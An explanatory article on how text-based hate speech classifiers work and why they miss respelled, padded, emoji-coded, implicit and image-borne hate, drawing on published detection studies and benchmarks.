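# Why text-based hate speech detectors weaken as content moves to images, audio, disappearing posts and encrypted messages

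## How a text-based hate speech classifier works

Hate speech detection means finding online posts and messages that attack people for who they are. Most automatic detectors are text-based classifiers, which are programs that take a string of text and return a label or a score. A platform can then remove a high-scoring post, queue it for a human moderator or leave it up. Researchers have built these classifiers since the early 2010s, mostly from tweets and forum comments. But people also spread hate in captioned pictures, voice chats, live video, posts that vanish after a day and encrypted group messages. A text-based classifier is useful for these only if somebody can obtain the content and convert it to text soon enough. How much information is lost in this process depends partly on how the classifier handles text.

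### What counts as hate speech

The United Nations explainer *Understanding hate speech* gives the working definition from the UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech. It covers "any kind of communication in speech, writing or behaviour" that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of an identity factor such as religion, ethnicity, nationality, race or gender. The definition includes images, cartoons, memes, gestures and symbols, but not criticism of states, public officials or the tenets of a faith. It has no legal force and is broader than the incitement that international human rights law prohibits.

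*Hate speech detection* (MacAvaney, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compares six definitions from platforms, scholars and an encyclopedia, which differ on whether an attack on a single person counts as hate speech and on which characteristics deserve protection. According to *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026), free speech law in the United States protects hate speech, while many other countries restrict speech that incites violence or unrest against minorities.

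Annotators (the people who label example posts for training) often disagree even when they share a definition. HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts, holds three crowdworkers' labels for each post: hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that the three workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Of the test posts they disagreed on, 42.6% had votes for both "hate speech" and "offensive" but none for "normal". Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because the workers also highlighted the words behind each decision, and pairs who disagreed about the label mostly highlighted overlapping words, sometimes exactly the same ones. They seem to have considered the same evidence but applied different thresholds for hate speech.

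Missing context is another cause. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of targeted communities to judge posts containing slurs that some in those communities have reclaimed as terms of solidarity. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Without knowing who wrote a post and with what intent, community members interpreted it differently, and interviews suggested that personal history added to the disagreement.

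Developers usually train on the majority label even when annotators disagree. Muhumuza and colleagues did so with BERT, a widely used language model, and it matched the majority label on about 80% of the posts where annotators had agreed and 58% of the disputed ones. So some of what looks like classifier error comes from disagreement about the correct label, even when a post contains no misspellings or images.

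### From posts to numbers

Building a classifier starts with thousands of labelled posts. The program splits each post into tokens, usually words, and often lowercases them and strips the punctuation. It then forms n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. The word bigrams of "GROUP are vermin" (GROUP stands for any targeted group) are "GROUP are" and "are vermin". The character trigrams of "vermin" are "ver", "erm", "rmi" and "min". Each distinct n-gram in the training posts becomes a column in a very wide table, and each post becomes a row of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The classifier bases its decision on these numbers, which are called features. Researchers call this representation a bag of words because it discards word order except within the n-grams.

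The usual number to put in a cell is a TF-IDF weight, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In the version that Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Ben-Misandry*, use, the weight of a term t that occurs in document d is

tfidf(t, d) = (1 + log tf(t, d)) · log(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the term occurs in the document, N is the number of training documents and df(t) is the number of them that contain the term. A term absent from the document gets a weight of zero. The first factor grows slowly as a term is repeated, and the second is larger for rarer terms. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 training posts contain "are" and only 20 contain "vermin". With natural logarithms, a single "are" then weighs log 2, about 0.7, and a single "vermin" weighs log 500, about 6.2. A term that occurs in none of the training posts has no column, so the program drops it.

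Rarity is no sign of hate, of course. Plenty of harmless words are as rare as "vermin". Deciding which features point towards hate is the classifier's job, and for years a standard choice was the linear support vector machine (SVM), which computes

f(x) = w·x + b

The vector x lists the post's features as numbers, w holds one weight for each feature, and b is a constant. The dot product w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. If f(x) is above zero, the classifier flags the post.

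Training means choosing w and b. Many choices may separate the hateful training posts from the harmless ones, and an SVM takes the boundary that leaves the widest gap, or margin, between the two. Give each training post a label yᵢ, +1 if it is hateful and −1 if not. If yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is at least 1 for every post, the margin is 2/‖w‖ wide, so small weights mean a wide margin. Real posts rarely separate that cleanly, and the training objective therefore allows violations at a price:

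minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The first term keeps the margin wide. The second, the hinge loss, is zero for a post on the correct side and outside the margin, and it grows steadily as a post moves into the margin or across the boundary. The constant C sets how much weight the second term gets relative to the first. A large C makes the boundary fit individual posts more closely, while a small C allows more mistakes in return for a wider margin. With more than two labels, developers commonly train one such classifier per label to separate it from all the others, then choose the label with the highest score.

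Because f(x) is a sum, anyone can find out why the classifier flagged a post by looking up which terms pushed the total above zero.

### Measuring how well it works

Every judgement falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are hateful posts that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are hateful posts that it passes. False positives (FP) are harmless posts that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless posts that it passes. From these counts:

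- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of hateful posts that the classifier catches
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged posts that really are hateful
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless posts that it flags
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low

Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, counting each class equally however few posts it has.

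Plain accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, can mislead badly when hate is rare. Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, tested several classifiers on 10,944 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, of which 1,196 contain hate speech. A program that never flagged anything would be right 89.1% of the time. Their TF-IDF classifier reached 89.7%, and gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, reached 93.2%. That looks like a close race, but the macro-F1 scores were 0.558 and 0.815. Working backwards from its two scores, the TF-IDF classifier caught only about one hateful sentence in ten. (It did much better after the researchers added reworded copies of the training sentences, which took its accuracy to 98.2%.)

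All these measures describe the posts in a test set. A voice message that nobody transcribed is not in the test set, so missing it does not lower the recall a study reports.

### The early studies

*Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) introduced one of the two collections of tweets that shaped much of the early work. Waseem and Hovy gathered 136,052 tweets by searching for slurs and related terms, and labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and the rest as neither. They used logistic regression, which also scores a post by w·x + b but fits the weights so that the score translates into a probability. It reached an F1 of 73.9 out of 100 with character n-grams of up to four letters, against 64.6 with word n-grams. Character fragments recur across related words and spellings, so the table has fewer empty cells.

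The make-up of the data matters as much as the score. All 1,972 racist tweets came from nine users, and viewers of one television cooking contest wrote many of the sexist ones. The fragments that counted most towards a racist label included pieces of the words "Islam" and "Muslim", and those that counted most towards a sexist label included "kat", apparently from a contestant's name. These weights partly reflect what nine people and one television audience were writing about, so there is little reason to expect them to hold for other data.

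In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) tried to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive. They sampled tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a crowd-sourced lexicon, and paid crowdworkers to sort them into hate speech, offensive or neither, which gave 24,802 labelled tweets. Only 5% were hate speech according to a majority of their coders, so a Hatebase term was weak evidence of hate speech. The team represented each tweet by TF-IDF weights for runs of one to three words and by measures of grammar, sentiment and readability. Logistic regression and a linear SVM performed best of the five methods they tried, and they chose logistic regression.

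The model's overall F1 was 0.90, but on the hate class its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, for an F1 of about 0.51. The overall figure is high because of the offensive tweets, which made up three quarters of the data. The model wrongly marked as hate about 5% of the offensive tweets and 2% of the innocuous ones. In a collection of this size and make-up, that amounts to roughly 1,000 false alarms, against some 750 hateful tweets caught. On most platforms, hate is rarer than one post in twenty, so the same rates would produce more false alarms for each hateful post caught. Hateful tweets that the model labelled "neither" tended to contain no slurs or curse words.

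By 2019 BERT was a serious rival to the SVM, and MacAvaney and colleagues tested how well an improved SVM could keep up. Their "multi-view" design gives each type of feature, such as single words or four-letter fragments, its own linear SVM, and a further SVM combines the outputs. This is meant to keep common features from outweighing rare but telling phrases. On a balanced set of Stormfront sentences, its accuracy was 0.803, against 0.820 for BERT. On Facebook comments labelled for aggression, its macro-F1 was 0.537, against 0.523 for BERT. Neural networks took the top two places on both Twitter datasets. The team still preferred the SVM, arguing that people whose posts a system removes need a reason they can contest, and that BERT's internal weights did not provide a clear one. Of the hateful Stormfront sentences that the SVM missed, 41% were recognisable as hateful only from the surrounding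 text.

The method is still in use. *Ben-Misandry* (October 2026) introduces a dataset of 5,000 Bengali comments about men. A linear SVM using character TF-IDF sorted them into six classes with 91.8% accuracy. A pair of neural networks reached 96.6%, but the SVM trained in 0.09 seconds on an ordinary processor. But GPT-4.1 wrote all the comments, and Nipu and colleagues warn that the classifiers may have partly learned that model's typical phrasing. *A Machine Learning Framework for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Text* (2026) also reports 93.4% accuracy for an SVM on 25,000 social media posts.

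Scores in the nineties usually come from tests on posts from the same source as the training posts. In *Baszta* (2026), a study of Polish safety classifiers, a TF-IDF model with logistic regression had a macro score of 0.868 on familiar data and 0.462 on text from a new source. On the new text, the neural network scored 0.496 and the best of the three classifiers scored 0.619. All the text was written Polish, so the logistic regression model's score fell by nearly half without any change of medium.

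### What transformers and language models changed

BERT belongs to a family of neural networks called transformers, which take a word's context into account. Older methods represent a word the same way wherever it occurs. *Approaches to Classifying Online Text as "Hate Speech"* (Murel, 2022) gives the example of "right", which had a single vector for all its meanings in older methods, whereas BERT computes a new vector for each occurrence from the words around it. Context matters for detecting hate speech because "GROUP are vermin" and "anyone who says GROUP are vermin should be ashamed" contain the same damning words, so a bag-of-words model has little to distinguish them by.

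Developers fine-tune a transformer already trained on a large body of general text by continuing its training on labelled posts. In *Ben-Misandry*, the network condenses each comment into 768 numbers, h, and a final layer computes Wh + b and turns the results into a probability for each class. This layer uses the old linear formula, with one row of weights per class. The improvement comes from its inputs, which now depend on how the words combine.

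How much this helps varies a lot between datasets. Nge and colleagues found a large improvement on Stormfront sentences. On tweets from American extremist groups, where much of the hate is implicit, every model they tried, including gpt-oss-20b, stayed below a macro-F1 of 0.50 after standard training.

A newer approach is to give a language model written rules to apply. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that take a policy and a piece of content together and return a verdict with reasons. An ordinary classifier never receives the policy and must infer the rules from labelled examples, so changing a rule requires new labels and retraining. With a language-model moderator, the platform edits the policy text instead. This is useful for hate speech because its definition is contested, though it doesn't resolve the disagreements. OpenAI also tested the models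 by counting a judgement as correct only if it was right under several policies at once, and its technical report gives the larger model's score as 46.3%.

Such moderators have not replaced trained classifiers. According to OpenAI, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and reasoning about every post takes too much time and computing power for a large platform. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the slower model examines. In this arrangement, the slower model never examines a post that the classifiers miss.

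Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity, closes on 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "de facto standard" for measuring toxicity in research. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

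The methods have changed much more than the input. An SVM, a fine-tuned BERT and Perspective all take text as input, and OpenAI lists the gpt-oss-safeguard models as text-only. Many other language models accept images, but a model that receives only text can moderate only what reaches it as text, just like the SVM.

### A worked example

An invented classifier with a two-word vocabulary is enough to show where detection fails. Each feature is 1 if its word is present and 0 if not. GROUP has a weight of 0.4, "vermin" has a weight of 1.6, and b is −1.2. The classifier ignores all other words and flags any score above zero.

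| Message | Known words | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "GROUP are vermin" | GROUP, vermin | 0.4 + 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.8 | flagged |
| The same sentence with "vermin" respelled into an unknown token | GROUP | 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 | passes |
| The same insult as a drawing, under a neutral caption | none | −1.2 | passes |

Lowering the threshold enough to catch the respelled insult would also flag every message that mentions the group, because "GROUP won the cup" has the same score, −0.8. The drawing scores −1.2, the same as an empty string or "dinner is at eight", so a threshold low enough to catch it would flag everything.

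The two failures need different repairs. The developer can address the respelled word with character n-grams or new training examples, though attackers can respond with new spellings. For the drawing, no choice of w and b helps, because every feature is zero. Replacing the SVM with a transformer would not help either if it received only the caption, so the system needs a component that examines the picture.

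### Five steps that must all succeed

A text-based classifier can catch a hateful message only if the service has access to the content. Under end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipients' devices hold the keys, so the company that carries the message has no readable text to score. The classifier must also judge a live stream or disappearing post while there is still something to stop, because a correct label an hour after the audience has left protects few people. The service must then convert the content into text, which is trivial for a typed comment but requires optical character recognition for writing inside an image and speech recognition for a voice. MacAvaney and colleagues mention that after the 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, users got round a block on the attacker's posts by sharing the words as images. Next, the program must represent the text as numbers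 that preserve what made it hateful, and the respelled "vermin" was lost at this step. Finally, the classifier decides whether the message is hateful. It can put even a well-represented message on the wrong side of the boundary, and in some cases annotators never agreed on where that boundary should be.

When access fails, the detector never receives the content, and when timing fails, it processes the content too late. When any of the other three steps fails, the detector receives the content in time but processes it incorrectly. Better classifiers help mainly with representation and decision.

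The losses also compound. If each of the five steps succeeds for 90% of the hateful messages that reach it, the system catches 0.9⁵ of them, or about 59%. A classifier that never made a wrong decision would raise that only to about 66%.

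## How hateful text is reworded to escape detection

A typed public comment is the easiest case for a text-based classifier because the platform can read it at once and has nothing to transcribe. But people have been rewording insults to get past filters since early chat rooms used keyword lists, and classifiers still misclassify many reworded insults. Some rewordings destroy the features that a classifier depends on, while others use ordinary words and rely on readers to infer the hateful meaning.

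### Respelling, spacing and padding

The invented two-word classifier missed a respelled "vermin" because the new spelling had no weight. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) measured how much such changes weaken real classifiers. They rebuilt seven from earlier papers, two based on character n-grams and five on whole words, and used a program to alter the hateful posts in the test sets by misspelling words, moving the boundaries between them or adding harmless words at the end of the post. They then tried adversarial training, which adds altered posts to the training data.

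The table gives F1 on the hateful class for two of the seven. The character model is a logistic regression trained on Wikipedia comments, and the word model is a neural network trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets.

| Change to the hateful posts | Character model | With adversarial training | Word model | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Typing errors | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
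| Digits in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Extra spaces | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| No spaces | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Words typical of harmless posts added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The attacks left harmless posts unchanged, so the number of false alarms stayed the same and the falls in F1 came entirely from lost recall. The word model lost more because it replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same "unknown" token. Without spaces, a whole message becomes one unknown token, and the model classifies it by whatever it has learned about that token. Adversarial training hardly helps, since a run-together sentence is useful in training only if exactly the same sentence reappears. The character model loses only the fragments that contain a space. Respelling also affects it less, because some fragments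 of the word survive. If the fifth letter of "vermin" changes, for example, the trigrams "ver" and "erm" remain.

Padding a hateful message with friendly words can work because a classifier adds up the weights of the words. Suppose the invented classifier also gave a friendly word a weight of −1.0. Adding that word to "GROUP are vermin" would lower the score from 0.8 to −0.2, and the message would pass. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that hateful words make a friendly post hateful, but friendly words don't make a hateful post harmless, a difference that a classifier ignores when it only sums weights. Character n-grams give little protection here because the padding is made of correctly spelled everyday words.

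When the team removed spaces and added one friendly word, F1 fell to 0.01 or less for all five word-based classifiers. The same changes lowered Perspective API's toxicity scores for nine insulting sentences from at least 0.88 to at most 0.37, even though Perspective had improved since a 2017 study. In that study, hand-altered versions of the nine sentences scored between 0.02 and 0.20. A year later, those versions scored between 0.38 and 0.94.

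Classifiers can also fail with no attacker involved. Six classifiers had macro-F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.86 on test posts from their own datasets, but between 0.11 and 0.51 on posts from the other datasets. After retraining on each dataset, very different designs performed about equally well, so the training data mattered more than the type of model. One classifier correctly passed 89% of tweets that were offensive but not hateful, because it had learned to associate the token for unknown words with harmless posts. On average, more than 40% of the words in each of those tweets were missing from its vocabulary.

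### HateCheck and its emoji extension

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test that shows which kinds of sentence a classifier gets wrong, which an F1 score doesn't. The researchers interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research and wrote 29 sets of short English sentences. Eighteen sets contain different expressions of hate, including slurs, threats and altered spellings. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that differ as little as possible from hateful ones, such as "I love GROUP" beside "I hate GROUP". Most of the test sentences come from templates filled in for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The team dropped any template on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the label, leaving 3,728 cases.

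Perspective got 89.5% of the hateful cases right but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. One version of BERT got 75.5% of the hateful cases and 36.0% of the harmless ones right, and another, trained on a different collection of tweets, got 65.5% and 48.5%. A commercial filter called SiftNinja instead passed nearly everything and caught 9% of the hate.

Altered spelling still worked against these newer models. Perspective caught 98.6% of plain statements of hatred, but only 68% to 89% of the hateful sentences in the five spelling tests. The BERT models caught 38% to 70% in those tests. BERT breaks an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces instead of discarding it, which evidently helped only in part. All three models did far worse on sentences such as "No GROUP deserves to die". Perspective classified 3.8% of these correctly, and neither BERT model reached 13%. The models seem to have given more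 weight to "GROUP" and "die" than to "no".

HateCheck did not cover emoji, so *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) added 3,930 test cases that did. Perspective recognised 98% of hateful sentences that named a group in words, but only 14% of those that used an emoji for the group. When emoji replaced both the group and the insult or threat, it caught none. It also flagged 80% of sentences that had been made harmless by replacing a threatening verb with a friendly emoji. Perspective seems to have relied on the words naming the group and largely ignored the emoji.

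Kirk and colleagues then asked trained annotators to write emoji posts that would fool a model called DeBERTa, and retrained the model on those posts. One round, with about 2,000 examples, raised its F1 on such posts from 0.49 to 0.77, while its F1 on plain text fell from 0.85 to 0.84. Two more rounds brought almost no further improvement.

Codes made of numbers or punctuation can be removed before a classifier analyzes the text. Some antisemitic users put a name or pronoun in triple brackets to mark the person as Jewish. All the classifiers that Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt removed punctuation first, so they would have deleted the brackets.

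### Harmless words with a hateful meaning

A program can look for strange spellings, but a euphemism or a dog whistle (a phrase that sounds innocent to most people but has a hateful meaning for insiders) may consist entirely of common words. The classifier has features for all of these words, but it has learned from thousands of ordinary posts to treat them as harmless, so it misclassifies the hateful post.

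The communication scholar Christian Baden describes several ways to disguise hateful text in a chapter of *Challenges and Perspectives of Hate Speech Research*, edited by Strippel, Paasch-Colberg and colleagues (2023). A writer can allude to an atrocity without naming it, quote a line that insiders will recognise or use a word like "they" whose meaning depends on someone else's comment. The meaning can also depend on events outside the conversation. "What a great day" seems pleasant unless the reader knows that it was posted just after a terrorist attack. Computing each word's meaning from the surrounding words, as a transformer does, doesn't help here because those words are harmless too.

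In his chapter, Baden argues this but doesn't measure it for hate speech. In his study of conspiracy theories, fewer than a tenth of references to them were entirely unambiguous, and he expects hate speech to be similarly evasive. The linguist Matthias Becker, whose team annotated more than 300,000 comments from mainstream sites in English, French and German, offers some support for this. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Matthias J. Becker on the Launch of Digital Hate Review*, he described codes, allusions and indirect speech as part of how hate appears in politically moderate settings.

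Irony can disguise hate further, since the literal words may suggest that the text isn't hateful. Human readers can't always tell either. HateCheck contains no humour because the people interviewed and the earlier research did not agree on when a joke is hateful. Writers often want irony to be ambiguous so that they can deny the hateful meaning.

Vocabulary also changes after training. A newly coined insult has no column in a TF-IDF table, and an old word with a new hateful sense keeps its old weight. Baden notes that a classifier adapts only after annotators have labelled enough examples of the new usage, and by then users may have switched to other wording. The poor scores on unfamiliar datasets, including those for Polish in *Baszta*, give a rough idea of how a change in vocabulary can affect detection, but they don't isolate that effect because topic, source and labelling rules also changed.

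### What current language models still miss

Language models have largely solved the problem on HateCheck itself. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran the test in September 2026 on four inexpensive Chinese models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful and harmless cases, was between 0.953 and 0.966. The 2020 results work out to 0.689 for Perspective and 0.56 and 0.57 for the BERT models. HateCheck has been public for years, so the newer models may have seen its sentences in training, but memorization alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

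The remaining errors vary with the group targeted. For each hateful template, Wang and Song compared the verdict on the version about women with those on the versions about the other six groups. Hy4 missed the versions about women 8.3 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. One of the BERT models had shown a much larger gap in 2020. Hy4's explanations suggest a reason for its gap. It would call "I really can't stand GROUP like you" hate speech when the group was trans people, but describe the same sentence about women as personal dislike of an individual. It also tended to miss a sentence in both its plain and respelled forms, so spelling was not the problem in those cases.

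Results for implicit hate, such as the low scores Nge and colleagues reported on extremist tweets, are worse but mostly older. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, often misread hate expressed through metaphor. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tests models on a similar task, detecting coded language in Chinese product reviews, though the reviews contain customers' complaints rather than hate. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but also raised more false alarms, while Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

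Researchers have given implicit hate less attention than it deserves. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. More than half of the studies used transformers or language models, but only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate and only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. These percentages measure what the studies examined, not how often the models failed, but they do mean that a high published score is often little evidence that a detector can recognise coded speech.

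The gaps are wider outside English. Fesaghandis and Maity attribute this to a shortage of labelled examples, posts that mix languages within a sentence, and insults that depend on local culture. Translating posts into English before checking them can lose that cultural meaning. Tests are also hard to adapt to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

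### Harmless posts flagged for their vocabulary

People interviewed for HateCheck worried about counterspeech, in which someone quotes or describes hate in order to oppose it. In 2020, Perspective wrongly flagged 84% of 173 sentences that quoted hate to denounce it. In 2026, MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 16% of the same sentences, even though some of its explanations described the insult as a quotation. That is a large improvement, but a platform that removed flagged posts would still have deleted 27 that objected to hate.

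Reclaimed slurs have proved harder to classify. Perspective correctly passed only 28.4% of the reclaimed uses in HateCheck, and none of those involving a slur against Black people or either of two slurs against gay men. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better than that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. On the slur against Black people, nearly every system agreed with the community's majority label no more often than chance.

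Some of that disagreement is unavoidable, because community members themselves agreed little on these posts, as Chance and colleagues found. The systems were also not the newest, and one, WildGuard, was built to screen requests to chatbots. Even so, WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, which disagreement among annotators cannot explain.

Harmless slang can trigger the same error. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, contains only examples judged harmless. A simple classifier that developers use to filter training text flagged 7.81% of them, and a version of BERT chosen because it detects implicit hate well flagged 31.16%. A model that detects implicit hate could well mistake unfamiliar slang for hostility, but two classifiers are too few to establish a general rule.

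*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimates from a tweet and the user's profile whether the author is LGBTQ+, and uses the estimate to judge slurs in Italian and Spanish. It performed about as well as an ordinary BERT model, so a platform using it would be guessing at its users' sexuality for no clear gain in accuracy.

### What the defences cost

Character-level models are a simple defence against respelling, but the fragments they rely on also occur in harmless words. "Permit" shares two trigrams with "vermin" ("erm" and "rmi"), as many as the respelling "verm1n" does. Longer fragments and well-chosen weights reduce this confusion but do not remove it.

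A platform can also normalise the text, for example by correcting the spelling before classification. In Gröndahl and colleagues' tests, a spell-checker raised the word model's F1 on posts with typing errors from 0.40 to 0.67. Another network reached only 0.43 with the spell-checker, compared with 0.61 after adversarial training. The team did not report false alarms separately, but normalisation risks causing them. Software that turns digits back into letters will also alter real numbers and product names, and software that matches misspellings of a slur will sometimes match a surname.

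Adversarial training recovered much more, as the table shows, but only for the kinds of change that the developers had thought of. It can also teach a model to treat the changes themselves as signs of hate. Before the emoji training, Kirk and colleagues' starting text model already flagged a third of the harmless sentences that had emoji or digits in place of letters, and the retrained models still had trouble with them. The models from the first two rounds also flagged emoji-free neutral sentences, such as "My new manager is GROUP", more than half the time. Padding the training posts with harmless words lowered the F1 of Davidson and colleagues' classifier on similarly padded posts from 0.45 to 0.30, probably because hateful posts were so rare in its data that it learned to associate the padding with the other classes.

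Frequent retraining can help a classifier keep up with new slang, but annotators have to keep labelling new posts. Retraining on euphemisms can also cause false alarms, because the same words have innocent uses. If a common word appears in 10,000 posts a day and 50 of them use it as a slur, a classifier that has learned to flag the word will catch all 50 but wrongly flag the other 9,950, a precision of 0.5%. The classifier needs context to distinguish the two uses, and a writer trying to avoid detection has good reason to leave that context out. Baden adds that searching more background text for it produces more accidental matches, and so more false alarms.

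Developers can adapt language models to new wording faster, by adding information to the prompt. *Enhancing Hate Speech Detection with Knowledge-Based Prompting for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that glossaries of slang and emoji improved GPT's macro-F1 on Vietnamese and English comments. However, the glossaries came from labelled training data, so they would lack terms that nobody had labelled yet. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist in-group language, describes earlier work in which a definition of "dog whistle" helped a language model explain the hidden meanings of such phrases. Detecting a phrase among thousands of innocent ones is harder than explaining one that a researcher has already picked out.

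Adding the written policy to the prompt has produced mixed results. When Wang and Song included HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap for women shrank from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4 stopped flagging 13 hateful statements about immigrants, with the stated reason that immigrants were not on the list.

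When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The instruction lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from flagging less of everything, including real abuse. Definitions also helped GPT-4o but made Llama 3.1 less accurate, so a platform would have to test each policy wording on the model it uses.

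## What a text classifier misses in images and memes

An image consists of pixels, so a text-based classifier can use only the words another program extracts from it and anything the user typed beside it. According to Meta's *The challenge of detecting hate speech* (2022), a lot of the hate speech the company finds on Facebook and Instagram is in photos or videos, and memes that combine words and pictures are harder for its technology than text.

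How much the classifier misses depends on where the hateful meaning is. The table gives an invented example of each of four cases.

| Where the hate is | Example | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| In writing inside the image | "GROUP are vermin" in white letters over a photo | The whole insult, if the software can read it |
| In the picture alone | A drawing of GROUP as rats, with no words | Nothing |
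| In the combination | "Time to take out the rubbish" over a photo of a GROUP family | A remark about housework |
| In the surrounding post | A photo of an empty street titled "Peace at last", in a thread about driving GROUP out of town | "Peace at last" |

### Writing inside an image

Optical character recognition (OCR) is software that turns writing inside an image into a text string. Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar (2018), in *Rosetta*, describe an early large deployment, which Facebook built to read hundreds of millions of uploaded images a day. They present it as a tool for search and recommendation, but a hate speech classifier would need the same steps:

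1. Find the text. Rosetta resizes the image so that its longer side is 800 pixels. A neural network then proposes rectangles that are likely to contain a word.
2. Recognise the characters. The program cuts out each rectangle, and a second network estimates which character is most likely at each position along it. It may produce "L-EE-A-RR-N-I-NN-G", where a dash means "no character here". The program merges repeated letters and drops the dashes, leaving "LEARNING".
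3. Order the words. Rosetta stores text with its location in the image, so a program that needs a sentence has to group the words into lines and decide which line comes first.
4. Pass on the string. The classifier then treats it like a typed comment.

If the first network misses a word, later steps can't recover it, and pale letters on a pale background are easy to miss. Unfamiliar styles of text are also hard to detect. Rosetta's engineers started with a public set of photographs that contained writing, but models trained on it did poorly on captions printed over photos. They added about 400,000 synthetic images with words in many fonts and sizes, and thousands of real images that people had labelled. Political memes can be harder to read than anything in such a collection. *Read as You See* (2025) describes many of them as distorted, blurred or full of barely readable text.

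Handwriting probably causes more errors than print, because letter shapes vary between writers and letters run together. Memes that mix scripts are also a problem, because Rosetta's design allows a separate recogniser for each language and each word must go to the right one. The wrong recogniser can only output the most similar characters from its own alphabet.

A recognition error has the same effect as a deliberate respelling. If the software reads the "m" in "vermin" as "rn", the classifier receives "verrnin". Borisyuk and colleagues consider one-character errors acceptable for many uses, but one can make a whole-word classifier miss an insult. A recogniser limited to dictionary words would avoid some of these errors, though it could not return slang or respelled slurs missing from its dictionary.

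Even when OCR reads every word correctly, the extracted text loses the image's layout. Many memes label the figures in a picture, and from the string "GROUP rats exterminator" a classifier can't determine which label belongs to which figure. OCR may also put lines in the wrong order. For *Feels Bad Man*, Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022) ran OCR on memes from the anonymous image board 4chan, then checked every extracted caption by hand to correct the arrangement of the text and restore slang that the software had misread. No platform could check hundreds of millions of images a day by hand.

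In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) measured how much these errors weaken a classifier. They gave a text-only BERT classifier the same memes twice, once with clean captions and once with captions extracted by an OCR program. Its F1 score fell by about a fifth, from 0.408 to 0.320, and since nothing else had changed, OCR errors account for the whole loss. The team also tested OCR programs on two sets of 100 memes that people had transcribed. The set-up that worked best on memes from Pinterest scored 0.67 on them, where 1 is a perfect match, but 0.32 on memes in another style.

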